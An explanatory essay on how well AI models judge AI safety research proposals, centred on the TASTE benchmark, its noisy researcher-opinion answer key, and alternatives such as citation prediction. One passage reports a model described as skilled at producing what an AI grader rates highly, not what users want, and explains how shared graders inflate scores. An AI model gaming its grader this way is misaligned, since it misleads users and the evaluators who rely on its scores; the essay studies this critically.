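Sometimes a judge must say which of two things is better, with no error to confirm and no committed answer to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models do this with proposals for AI safety research. Some laboratories hope to automate this research, and choosing a poor project can waste months.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when they felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

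The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50%, although both were among the best models at practical tasks. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, which is within two standard deviations of chance. Almost all the models scored in that range, so the test can't rank them. Fable 5's 60% may also be partly luck, since it is the highest of many scores. But most of the models are clearly below 77%.

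TASTE does have an answer key, but one made of opinions. Suppose two researchers are equally good, each picks the truly better proposal with probability $r$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$r^2+(1-r)^2 = 0.77$$

This gives an $r$ of about 0.87, so a perfect judge would agree with the key on only 87% of the pairs, ten points more than a typical researcher. If the researchers also shared some mistaken preferences, a model that imitated them could score higher than a perfect judge. In Manheim's imaginary chess test, grandmasters' opinions failed as a standard in much the same way.

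Some of the models' disagreements with the researchers might therefore be reasonable. But scores near 50% make it hard to believe that this explains the disagreements in general, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence for a simpler explanation. When two proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

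A grader's poor judgement also affects the models trained on its ratings. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If developers train a model to get high ratings from one AI grader and testers then use a similar grader, the model's score will rise whether or not its work improves.

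Outcomes would be a better standard than opinions. *TastyBench* asks models to predict which papers will gain citations faster. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research, and a fashionable topic can attract them without being important. A laboratory could instead carry out both proposals in a pair and compare the results. That might take months for each pair, and someone would still have to decide which result was worth more.
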